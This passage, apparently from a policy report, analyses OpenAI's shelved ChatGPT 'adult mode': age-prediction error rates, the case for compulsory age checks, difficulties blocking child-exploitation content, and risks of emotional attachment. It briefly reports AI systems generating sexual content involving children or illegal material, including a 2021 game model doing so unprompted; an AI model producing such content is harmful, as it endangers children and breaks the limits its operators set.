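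That description is consistent with several histories of adult mode. Altman may have wanted it and left Simo to deliver it. She may have wanted it too, or have argued for age prediction as a condition of going ahead. His public commitment in October suggests that he cared about the feature, and it would have been hard for her to reverse alone. But no memo, meeting record or named witness has come to light that shows what either of them argued internally. Simo's public advocacy is well documented, but it is weak evidence that she advocated for adult mode inside OpenAI, since executives routinely defend company plans that they did not originate.

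In the same profile, a former Meta colleague recalls that Simo once told a team, after a contentious meeting, not to waste time trying to change her mind. That dispute was at another company and nothing connects it to adult mode, so it doesn't show how she received Beiermeister's objections. TechCrunch's *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* identifies Simo, in its account of the dismissal, as the executive who had given reporters the launch date. It does not describe her as Beiermeister's opponent in an internal argument.

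The Decoder reports that by the time the council discussed adult mode in January 2026, OpenAI had already told council members it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. The decision seems to have been firm by then, but The Decoder attributes it only to "the company".

Simo also had a part in the change of priorities that came before OpenAI shelved adult mode. In March 2026 she told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman and the chief research officer Mark Chen, were looking for areas to deprioritise, according to Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, as quoted by Futurism's *Code Crimson*. She wanted the company to concentrate on productivity, above all for businesses. OpenAI shelved adult mode under this policy later that month, but her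 quoted remarks don't mention the feature, so they don't show that shelving it was her personal decision.

She went on medical leave at the start of April. On 9 July she announced that she would not return to her post, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that she stayed on as an adviser. OpenAI had already put adult mode on hold when her leave began, so her absence can't explain that decision.

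## Could OpenAI keep adult content away from teenagers?

A month before Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica, OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". Beiermeister reportedly thought that OpenAI could not do enough to keep teenagers away from adult content, and Simo wanted better age prediction before adult mode launched. Figures leaked in March 2026 suggest that the software was far from good enough on its own. Requiring every adult mode user to prove their age would have been a much stronger barrier, but it is unclear whether OpenAI planned to do so.

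### How age prediction works

Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the extra protections anyway, so age prediction is mainly for those who give a false one. When OpenAI began the rollout in January 2026, it said the software considers how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's help page adds the general topics the user talks about. Fast Company's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) also lists media users generate with tools such as Sora, which neither of OpenAI's descriptions mentions. OpenAI does not disclose how much weight each signal carries.

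Because the stated age is only one signal, the software can override a false date of birth. When it estimates that an account belongs to a minor, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or body shaming. It also limits sexual and romantic role-play, which adult mode would have allowed. The rest of ChatGPT still works. Estimates can change, so ChatGPT may move an account it has long treated as an adult's into the teenage version. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

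Adults whom the software wrongly restricts can verify their age through Persona. Biometric Update, a trade publication, calls this an appeals process. Adults whom the software classifies correctly usually never see it. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

This arrangement depends heavily on the age-prediction software. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, pointed out before the rollout that ChatGPT lacked the checkpoints other services can fall back on, such as app-store gates and credit-card checks. J therefore argued in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that age prediction would be "the first line of defense" rather than a backstop.

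### The 12% figure and the 10% figure

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that age prediction had classed about 12% of minors as adults. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, and The Decoder both describe the figure as a share of minors. The Decoder adds that the rate was that high "at times", so it evidently varied.

Later that month the Financial Times reported an error rate for the same software. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the rate at about 10% and says this means roughly one in ten users could be misclassified. Business Today (2026) and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put it above 10%. None of the three says whether the errors were minors classed as adults, adults classed as minors, or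 both.

The two newspapers may have reported the same number, since 12% is "over 10%" and the reports came out within weeks of each other. Futurism credits the figure of more than 10% to the Journal's sources. But if the Financial Times meant the share of all users whom the software misclassified, its figure measures something else and is almost useless for judging adult mode.

An overall error rate doesn't show how many minors the software misses. *ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, cites OpenAI's count of more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by September 2026. About 100 million weekly users are under 18, according to the Journal. If the total is rounded to 1 billion, software that classified every user as an adult would miss every minor and have an error rate of 10%. Software that caught every minor but misclassified 100 million of the 900 million adults would have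 the same error rate.

Both reports could also be right. If the software missed 12% of minors (12 million people) and wrongly restricted just under 10% of adults (88 million), it would misclassify 100 million people, again 10% of users.

OpenAI did not dispute either figure in the replies that the press quoted. It told the Financial Times that age prediction performed "in line with industry standards", but did not say which standards it meant. Business Today reports that the company was still working on accuracy. J lists Meta, YouTube, Roblox and TikTok among the platforms that had already adopted age prediction. Even if OpenAI's claim is true, it isn't very reassuring, because an error rate that is tolerable for choosing a teenager's default settings may be far too high for letting someone into erotic chats.

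The 12% figure has its own weaknesses. To measure how many minors its software misses, OpenAI needs a group of users whose real ages it knows, and the coverage doesn't describe that group. If it consisted largely of teenagers who had given their true age, for instance, they would have been easier to identify than teenagers who lie. The figure also isn't broken down by age, which matters because letting through mostly 17-year-olds is a much smaller failure than letting through 13-year-olds at the same rate. Fast Company asks how software can tell a 16-year-old at school from a 19-year-old at college when they talk to ChatGPT about similar things, so the misses were probably concentrated among older teenagers.

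### How many teenagers might have reached adult mode

ChatGPT would have treated 12 million under-18s as adults in a given week if the Journal's 12 per cent rate applied to all 100 million of them.

OpenAI may not have calculated the 12% rate across all minors. Suppose that half of the 100 million minors gave their real age at sign-up and so got the teenage protections automatically. If the 12% applies only to the half who lied, the software missed 6 million. If it applies to all minors, the software missed 12 million, all from the half who lied, which is 24% of the teenagers it was meant to find.

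Nor would every missed teenager have ended up in an erotic conversation. Altman had promised that users would get erotica only if they asked for it, so exposure depends on two more numbers:

*minors exposed = minors missed × share who turn on adult mode × share who pass any further check*

Neither of the last two numbers is public. As an illustration only, suppose that 10% of missed teenagers tried to turn on adult mode. With no further check, 1.2 million would get in. An age check that stopped 95% of them would reduce that to 60,000.

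The Decoder writes that a 12% error rate "could give millions of teenagers access to erotic chats". That is right if access means that nothing else blocks them. Millions is probably too high for the number who would use the feature, though the 10% in the illustration could easily be too low. Teenagers who lie about their age are likely to be more interested in adult content than other teenagers, so those the system misses are not a random sample.

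### What a stricter setting would cost

OpenAI could have missed fewer minors without improving the software by lowering the score at which it restricts an account. Systems of this kind typically score each account on how likely its owner is to be under 18. A lower cut-off catches more teenagers but also restricts more adults. Better software reduces both errors, but no cut-off can separate a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old who behave alike.

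With 900 million adults and 100 million minors, each percentage point of adults is nine times as many people as a percentage point of minors. If a stricter cut-off halved the missed-minor rate from 12% to 6% and raised the share of restricted adults by five points, it would protect 6 million more teenagers and put 45 million more adults into the teenage version. The five points are invented, but any stricter cut-off would restrict some additional adults.

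Adults complained soon after the January rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who had been put into "teen mode" by mistake and thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. The complaints don't show how common the mistake was, since people the software had classified correctly had no reason to post.

OpenAI says its policy is to use the safer setting when it is not confident of someone's age. That is hard to reconcile with software that mistook 12% of minors for adults. Either the software rated those teenagers as very likely to be adults, or OpenAI required fairly little confidence before treating someone as an adult, perhaps to avoid annoying adult users.

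OpenAI could, however, have kept a lenient cut-off for ordinary use of ChatGPT and required much more certainty that a user was an adult before it unlocked erotica. Only adults who wanted erotic chats would then have lost out, and they could have verified their age with Persona. This would have been a sensible compromise, and it would have come close to requiring proof of age from everyone who used the feature.

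### Proof of age for everyone who wants adult mode

The best reply to the worry about teenagers is that the share of minors the software mistakes for adults hardly matters if everyone must prove their age to turn on adult mode. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would still have to get past Persona. If OpenAI had planned to require this proof, much of the alarm over the 12% figure in March 2026 was misplaced.

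The evidence conflicts on how OpenAI planned to check users' ages. Altman promised erotica to "verified adults", and Business Today reports that the feature would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. But The Next Web writes that OpenAI was relying on age prediction "rather than hard identity checks". When Fortune asked in October 2025 how the age gate would work, OpenAI said that adults could prove their age to unlock the full service if the software could not confirm it. By that description, an adult whom the software recognised would not have needed to prove anything. Simo's condition also suggests that checks would not have been compulsory, because OpenAI would have had less reason to wait for better age prediction if every user had to prove their age.

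Even with a compulsory check, more teenagers could get through than the 60,000 in the earlier illustration, which counts only those the software misses. The other 88 million can go to Persona too, because users leave the teenage version by verifying their age, and a successful check overrides the software's estimate. The table below again assumes that 10% of all minors try to reach adult mode. Apart from the Journal's two figures, the inputs are invented.

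| Share of minors who beat the age check | Minors who get in if only accounts classed as under 18 must prove age | Minors who get in if everyone must prove age |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.29 million | 100,000 |
| 5% | 1.64 million | 500,000 |
| 20% | 2.96 million | 2 million |

Compulsory proof is better in every row, but its advantage is very large only when the check is hard to beat, and most of it disappears when the check is weak. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because a compulsory check would discourage some teenagers from trying.

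Persona's age check may ask for a selfie, a document or both. With a document, it checks the date of birth and whether the selfie matches the photograph, so a teenager would need a convincing fake or the document of an older relative with a very similar face. A selfie alone is much weaker evidence, because it replaces an age estimate based on behaviour with one based on a face, and a 17-year-old can look 19. OpenAI could have made selfies safer by requiring a document from anyone who looked younger than, say, 25, but its help page doesn't give the apparent age at which Persona lets someone through.

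Outside tests of ChatGPT don't show what share of teenagers could beat Persona. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in age assurance, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). That test came before the general rollout of age prediction. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT from July to September 2026, but ChatGPT never asked the testers for a selfie or a document. The share is therefore the least certain number in the calculation, and the case for compulsory proof depends on it more than on any other.

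#### Borrowed accounts

Even a perfect age check shows only that an adult was present at the time. A teenager who picks up a parent's tablet or knows an older brother's password gets whatever the account's owner has unlocked. OpenAI's current rules make this worse because the company stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. Age prediction might otherwise detect a 14-year-old who used the account every afternoon for homework.

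Families share access to services meant to exclude children. Buffone and Froehlig, who work on AI risk at the company CLARA, cite surveys in which up to 60% of children under 13 were on age-restricted platforms, mostly with a parent's knowledge or help. That evidence is only loosely relevant, since parents who help a child join a social network would rarely help one read erotica. But a child can use a shared login without anyone's approval. The Expert Council warned that minors would find ways around the protections, and borrowing an account is one of the easiest. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by continuing to run age prediction on verified accounts or by putting a separate passcode on adult mode.

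#### Privacy

The stronger age check would have reduced adults' privacy. OpenAI promises on its help page that Persona deletes a selfie or document within seven days of verification, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. If both companies keep to this, a leak from OpenAI could not include anyone's passport photograph, but it could still connect a person's erotic conversations with an account and a date of birth. Some adults would reasonably refuse that risk, and others don't have the right documents. Discord, a chat platform, had already dropped Persona after a backlash over privacy.

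Age prediction also intrudes on everyone's privacy, because the software has to analyze when people use ChatGPT and what they discuss. J describes such analysis as edging "closer to surveillance". Collecting less data would protect privacy but could make the software less accurate. OpenAI lets users who dislike the analysis verify their age instead, if verification is available for their account. For adult mode, a compulsory age check seems fairer, because only people who choose the feature would have to provide sensitive evidence.

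#### The law

Laws in some places might have required OpenAI to check users' ages. More than 20 American states require age checks for pornographic websites, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025. Most of these laws apply only where a large part of a site's content, typically a third or more, is pornographic, according to NYU CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*. They probably would not have covered ChatGPT, which people use mainly for other things. Britain's Online Safety Act has no such threshold and requires "highly effective" age assurance from services that allow access to pornography. If the act covered adult mode's text, software that missed one minor in eight seems unlikely to have met that standard.

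### How small a leak would have been acceptable

J asks how accurate age prediction needs to be when a person misclassified as an adult may be 13. OpenAI has not answered this in any of its statements about age prediction, so it is unclear how accurate "better age prediction" would have to be.

Mark Cuban predicted that no parent would trust OpenAI to keep children out and that families would turn to other chatbots (Fortune, 2025). His is a business argument that depends on parents' trust, so even a very accurate age check might not be enough, because parents can't see what share of minors get through and would judge by the stories they heard.

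A more useful measure is the extra exposure alone, which would come mostly from teenagers who aren't looking for erotica but find the setting while using ChatGPT for something else. A compulsory check would stop nearly all of them, because submitting an identity document takes deliberate effort. Age prediction alone would stop only those it recognised as teenagers. Beiermeister's reported doubt about teenagers therefore looks well founded if OpenAI meant to rely on prediction, but considerably weaker if it meant to require documents from everyone.

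### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept developing its age controls after it shelved adult mode. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot with stricter rules and more help with studying. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the software estimates to be under 18, gets it automatically. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said teenagers would not need to create a new account or change anything. OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

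The new rules go beyond blocking sexual role-play. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the chatbot should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules widen the gap between the teenage and adult versions, so mistakenly giving a teenager the adult version has more serious consequences.

OpenAI did not publish a new accuracy figure at launch. It said it had begun publishing tests of how its models handle sensitive subjects with under-18s, but those tests cover what ChatGPT writes once it is treating someone as a teenager, not how often it fails to recognize one. On its help page, as of November 2026, OpenAI said only that age prediction "is not perfect". The Journal's 12% remains the best public estimate, though OpenAI has since spent months more working on the software.

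Critics noticed the gap on the day of the launch. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI was detecting teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, called for independent testing (So 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). The first press tests didn't show how well detection worked. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, describes a Business Insider reporter who talked the chatbot into writing an essay, but the account was registered to a 15-year-old, so there was no false or missing age to detect.

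The Youth AI Safety Institute, for which Torney and Radesky were writing, then tried to trigger the software. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents would. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated the age correctly in its replies, but it never moved an account into the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

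This result is worse than the 12% figure suggests. If the software had an independent 88% chance of catching each account, the chance of missing three in a row would be less than 0.2%. Most likely, the 88% doesn't apply to accounts like these. The software's signals include an account's age and its patterns of use over time, so a week may be too short for it to estimate the user's age. Real teenagers might also differ from adult testers in ways that the software detects. The Institute's result therefore can't be used to estimate how often the software misses minors, but it indicates that a teenager who opens an account with a false birthday can stay classed as an adult for at least a week. If adult mode had been available to every account classed as an adult, those "13-year-olds" could have switched it on.

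The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and wants OpenAI to keep them off it for now. It discloses in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from industry, including from makers of some products it evaluates. However, OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors, and the Institute also reported results in the company's favour. On accounts registered to teenagers, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the August launch. It still played along as a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?", but the block on explicit material held, so the weak point was recognising teenagers in the first place.

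Fowler (2026) presents the same tests on the Institute's behalf in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* and argues that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. Requiring stronger checks for all of ChatGPT would mean collecting selfies or documents from hundreds of millions of adults who only want help with ordinary tasks. The checks would affect far fewer people and protect against a more specific harm if OpenAI required them only for an erotic setting.

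A simpler safeguard would be for ChatGPT to stop an erotic chat as soon as a user claimed to be under 18, and to require proof of age before continuing. The tests showed that ChatGPT could detect a user's claim to be 13, even though the account's classification stayed the same. OpenAI has reasons not to reclassify an account over one sentence, since adults write fiction in a child's voice and parents type questions for their children, but those reasons are much weaker in an erotic chat.

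## Could OpenAI allow erotica and still block child-exploitation content?

An adult who asks ChatGPT for child-exploitation content would pass any age check, so OpenAI has to stop the chatbot from writing it. Beiermeister reportedly doubted that the company's mechanisms for blocking such content were good enough. In March 2026, about two months after she left, newspapers reported that OpenAI was having trouble separating the erotica it wanted to allow from material it wanted to block. No published figure shows how serious the problem was.

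### Why a partial ban is harder to enforce

To block child-exploitation content, OpenAI can control the text a model learns from, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations for forbidden content. A ban on nearly all sexual content makes each of these easier.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on sample requests paired with the answers they want. If every sexual request in the samples ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse based on the topic alone. Adult mode would have needed nearly identical samples that call for opposite answers because one fact differs, such as a character's age or whether the context shows consent. The model would have to learn which fact matters and keep track of it through a long conversation.

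A classifier that wrongly flags lawful erotica as child-exploitation content does little harm while OpenAI bans erotica, because the company would refuse the request anyway. Once OpenAI allows erotica, every false alarm interrupts a customer who is using the feature as intended.

False alarms can add up quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose adults have a million erotic conversations and one in a thousand contains forbidden content. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would catch 950, miss 50 and raise 9,990 false alarms. More than nine in ten flagged conversations would be lawful. OpenAI uses human reviewers to check possible abuse flagged by its classifiers, so its staff could read nearly 11,000 private chats to find the 950 that broke the rules.

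OpenAI might still be able to allow erotica and block child-exploitation content. It could tell the model to stop whenever it is unclear that every character is an adult. This would irritate novelists, but it is a defensible restriction for a feature of this kind. Language models have also become much better at following context in recent years. But OpenAI would have needed a very low failure rate on the forbidden content while still offering something that adults wanted to use.

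### The training problems reported in March 2026

According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios involving child sexual abuse or a lack of consent. A news report copied on the site techyes attributes this to people familiar with the matter and says such problems contributed to the feature's delay.

This is the closest public support for Beiermeister's doubt about the filters. It concerns the same kind of content and describes a trade-off that would make a complaint about filters a reason to object to adult mode. But "struggling" could describe a model that failed one test in ten or one in a hundred thousand. The report also describes OpenAI's work in early 2026, and the mechanisms she criticised before she left may have been different.

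Later in March the Financial Times reported on the training itself. Its account reached most readers through summaries, which disagree about what went wrong:

| Summary | Where the illegal material caused trouble |
|---|---|
| The Next Web | In what the models wrote after training on datasets with sexual content |
| Engadget | In removing illegal behaviour, without specifying whether from the data or the output |
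| Newser | In the sexual datasets |
| heise online | In the training material |

According to The Next Web, which has the most detailed account, OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than they expected to make them produce explicit material reliably. When the engineers used datasets that included such material, the models also wrote about illegal acts, and those outputs were difficult to filter out. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes its account of the difficulties to two people familiar with the matter. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* instead describe a problem with cleaning the data.

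Both versions could be true, since a model trained on badly cleaned data tends to reproduce what is in it. If the datasets were the main cause, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by cleaning them more thoroughly or commissioning new ones. If the models wrote forbidden scenes even after careful cleaning, the company would have needed to rely more on refusal training and classifiers. Even clean data can't guarantee a safe model, because language models combine things they learned separately.

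The examples that The Next Web and Engadget repeat from the Financial Times report are bestiality and incest, not child abuse. The report is therefore evidence that selective filtering was hard in general, but only indirect evidence about the content that reportedly worried Beiermeister. OpenAI may well have worked harder on blocking child-exploitation content than on anything else. Its engineers also found these failures before any customer did, which is to the company's credit. xAI fared worse with images. Axios reports that Grok generated illegal child sexual abuse material when prompted, and that a safety patch did not stop the non-consensual sexualised images.

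### What OpenAI found in 2021

OpenAI had faced a version of this problem five years earlier. Steven Adler, who led its product safety team at the time, described the episode in a New York Times essay in October 2025, about two weeks after Altman announced that erotica was coming. This account follows the reprint in the Indian newspaper DT Next, titled *Moral hazard*.

In the spring of 2021, Adler's team discovered that many stories in a prominent customer's role-playing game became sexual, and that some of these involved children. The game used OpenAI's technology to write the stories interactively with its players. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. Players introduced the sexual content in some cases, and the AI did in others.

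Altman and Simo both promised that ChatGPT users would get erotica only if they asked for it, which assumes that the user decides where a conversation goes. In the game, however, a player could apparently get sexual content without asking. A safeguard that checks only users' requests would miss such cases, so OpenAI would also have to check what the model writes. Erotic role-play makes this harder because the user has asked the model to make up parts of the story.

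The 30% figure is easy to misuse because it measures how much of the play in a single game was lewd, not how much involved children. The models of 2021 were also far weaker than those OpenAI was preparing for adult mode.

After months of debate about users' freedom, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler writes that the company was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, particularly people with mental-health difficulties, rather than about erotica itself. It also had no tools for managing erotic use safely, and decided to wait before allowing it.

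Although the team had found sexual content involving children, Adler does not give that as the main reason for the ban. The lack of tools may have included a lack of good filters, but Adler connects it more closely with users' mental health. His account shows that OpenAI knew from experience how a product with open-ended stories could produce child-exploitation content, but it is weaker evidence that the company thought filtering was impossible.

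Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and studied these issues independently for another year before the essay appeared. Adler doubted, mostly because of mental health concerns, that the company was ready to bring erotica back and wanted it to prove that it was. Nothing in the essay suggests inside knowledge of adult mode's filters.

### OpenAI's ban and how the company enforces it

OpenAI forbids anyone to use its services to sexualise a person under 18. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), which OpenAI published two weeks before Altman's announcement, says the ban covers fictional stories as well as images, and applies to other companies that build products on its models. Adult mode would not have changed the ban, and nobody in the dispute is known to have wanted to weaken it.

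The company described several layers of enforcement. It removes abuse material from its training data so that models don't learn to produce it, and it trains the models to refuse. It compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method called hash matching, and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for new ones. It also checks users' prompts and runs classifiers that consider the context of a conversation, and human experts review what those classifiers flag. In a second document, published that October, OpenAI (2025) added that classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

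OpenAI admitted that "even the most advanced systems aren't foolproof". It had seen users try to make its models write sexual fiction about minors. It said its systems were designed to detect and block those attempts, but not how many succeeded. Users made these attempts while ChatGPT still restricted erotica, so the filters that Beiermeister would have known already had to handle them.

OpenAI also says that US law limits how thoroughly it can test its protections. Creating child sexual abuse material is a crime, even in a simulation, so the company can't try to make its models produce it and count the failures. Federal law defines this material as visual, so the restriction applies most clearly to image tools. It is less clear how much it limits tests of written fiction.

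### What the reporting figures count

OpenAI reports suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That was 69% more reports than in the same months of 2025, when it sent 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content.

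The rise in reports could mean that ChatGPT was becoming more dangerous or that OpenAI was getting better at catching offenders, and the totals can't distinguish between the two. More users would also raise the totals. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it counts follow-up reports too. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, which builds free online-safety software, makes the general point that such figures reflect how much companies detect and report rather than how much abuse there is.

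For adult mode specifically, OpenAI's reporting totals may omit written material. OpenAI gives images and videos as its examples of reported content, and it counts user uploads as well as attempts to generate content. It says it bans users who try to get the model to write sexual fiction about minors, but reports them to NCMEC when apparent abuse material is involved. A purely written attempt may therefore lead to a ban without appearing in the totals, and a successful attempt that the classifiers missed would not appear either.

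### The tools announced in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced new measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The main one is a classifier, free to approved organisations, that detects child sexual abuse in images, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would save reviewers a lot of work, since each flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

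OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier performs and where it fails. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They call the gap a serious concern but praise OpenAI for publishing it, because other makers release no comparable figures. Camille François, who co-wrote the paper, is at ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, but the praise seems fair. ROOST adds that the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

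These are the most detailed figures OpenAI has released on child-exploitation content, but they are almost irrelevant to adult mode, which the company planned to limit to text. An image classifier can't detect such content in a written story, so it would have helped only when a user uploaded a picture.

When someone tries to find child abuse material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and directs the person to help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it may restrict the account for longer, close it or report the person to the authorities. This looks milder than OpenAI's 2025 promise to report and ban anyone who tried to generate or upload such material, though the warnings may be meant for less serious cases. The warnings also depend on OpenAI recognising the attempt.

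OpenAI does have tools for text. In a technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text according to a written policy, OpenAI gives the larger one a score of 82.9% on its own moderation dataset and 79.3% on another, called ToxicChat. The score is known as F1 and combines two rates:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that the model flags. A classifier that scores around 80% wrongly flags a fair number of texts, misses a fair number that break the rules, or both. But these datasets cover general moderation, and OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better. OpenAI might have built one for adult mode, although collecting that many examples of child-exploitation text would be distressing and legally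 delicate.

None of these figures measures the failure that Beiermeister reportedly feared. A useful test would give ChatGPT the same forbidden requests with erotica switched off and switched on, and compare how often it complied. It would also have to count how often the model introduced forbidden content into an ordinary erotic conversation unprompted, as the AI did in the 2021 game. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI never released adult mode. If the company ran it before shelving the feature, it hasn't published the results.

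## Would erotic chats harm adult users?

Even perfect age checks and content filters would not protect an adult from becoming too attached to the chatbot. In February 2026, the Journal reported that OpenAI researchers had warned that sexual content could deepen users' attachment to AI personas, the characters a chatbot plays. In March, the Journal reported more risks that employees had flagged, which The Decoder lists as compulsive use, a tendency toward increasingly extreme content, and the displacement of real social and romantic relationships.

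These predictions are separate, since a person can use erotic chats compulsively without feeling anything for the character, as people do with pornography, or be devoted to a character and still see friends every weekend. The press summaries don't name the employees or describe any data they had. Beiermeister's own reported fear of harm was less specific.

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT that became so flirtatious on a live stream that the company cut the sound, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The voice led OpenAI's safety researchers to conduct the company's first research on users' emotional wellbeing, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous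 enough, three employees said, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later.

In another case, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone worried that a model from spring 2025 was too prone to keep conversations going. OpenAI overruled the team after tests showed that users kept coming back, according to the same New York Times investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Neither case involved erotica, but both make it more plausible that OpenAI could override a warning about attachment to release a feature people wanted.

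### The Expert Council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on the same day in October 2025 that Altman promised erotica. The council had met once by then. OpenAI's account of that meeting in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) doesn't mention erotica. The council's role was to advise, and OpenAI wrote that it remained "responsible for the decisions we make".

Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, collected what the members had said before about chatbots and other technology:

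| Member | Field | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Young people's social media use | Chatbots might help to teach children, if researchers learn how children bond with them |
| Mathilde Cerioli | AI and child development | Children raised with endlessly accommodating AI may become unable to handle contradiction |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Computing and mental health | A bond with a machine can be better than no connection at all |
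| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Psychology | Using social AI among children and vulnerable people raises "immense" ethical concern |
| Sara Johansen | Digital mental health | AI has great potential for mental health support but raises problems of privacy and trust |
| David Mohr | Technology for treating depression and anxiety | AI is not close to being able to act as a therapist |
| Andrew Przybylski | Human behaviour and technology | Data do not show that internet access has broadly harmed mental health |
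| Robert K. Ross | Public health | None reported |

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could lead users to form an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to reach it. The Decoder says at one point that the council "voted", but its fuller account and Engadget's describe only objections and warnings, so there may have been no formal vote.

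One unnamed member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", a phrase that echoed a lawsuit accusing ChatGPT of becoming a teenager's "suicide coach". The member was thinking of people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. An extract in Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* limits the warning to a launch "without major updates to ChatGPT", a condition that Engadget and The Decoder omit. With that condition, the remark is a criticism of ChatGPT as it was in January, and the member might have accepted erotica in a safer version.

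OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead with adult mode, so they could perhaps influence its details, but apparently not whether it would exist.

The panel's unanimous opposition is impressive because De Choudhury and Johansen had both seen benefits in chatbots, and Przybylski had challenged an earlier alarm about technology. But the members' listed fields are mostly mental health, technology and child development, and none is sexuality. They were also predicting the effects of a product nobody had used. Their opposition was a good reason to test adult mode carefully, but it doesn't show how many adults the feature would have harmed.

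By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed only six members, without Johansen and Przybylski. It did not explain the change.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

Two weeks after announcing the council, OpenAI published an estimate of users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its definition includes signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment".

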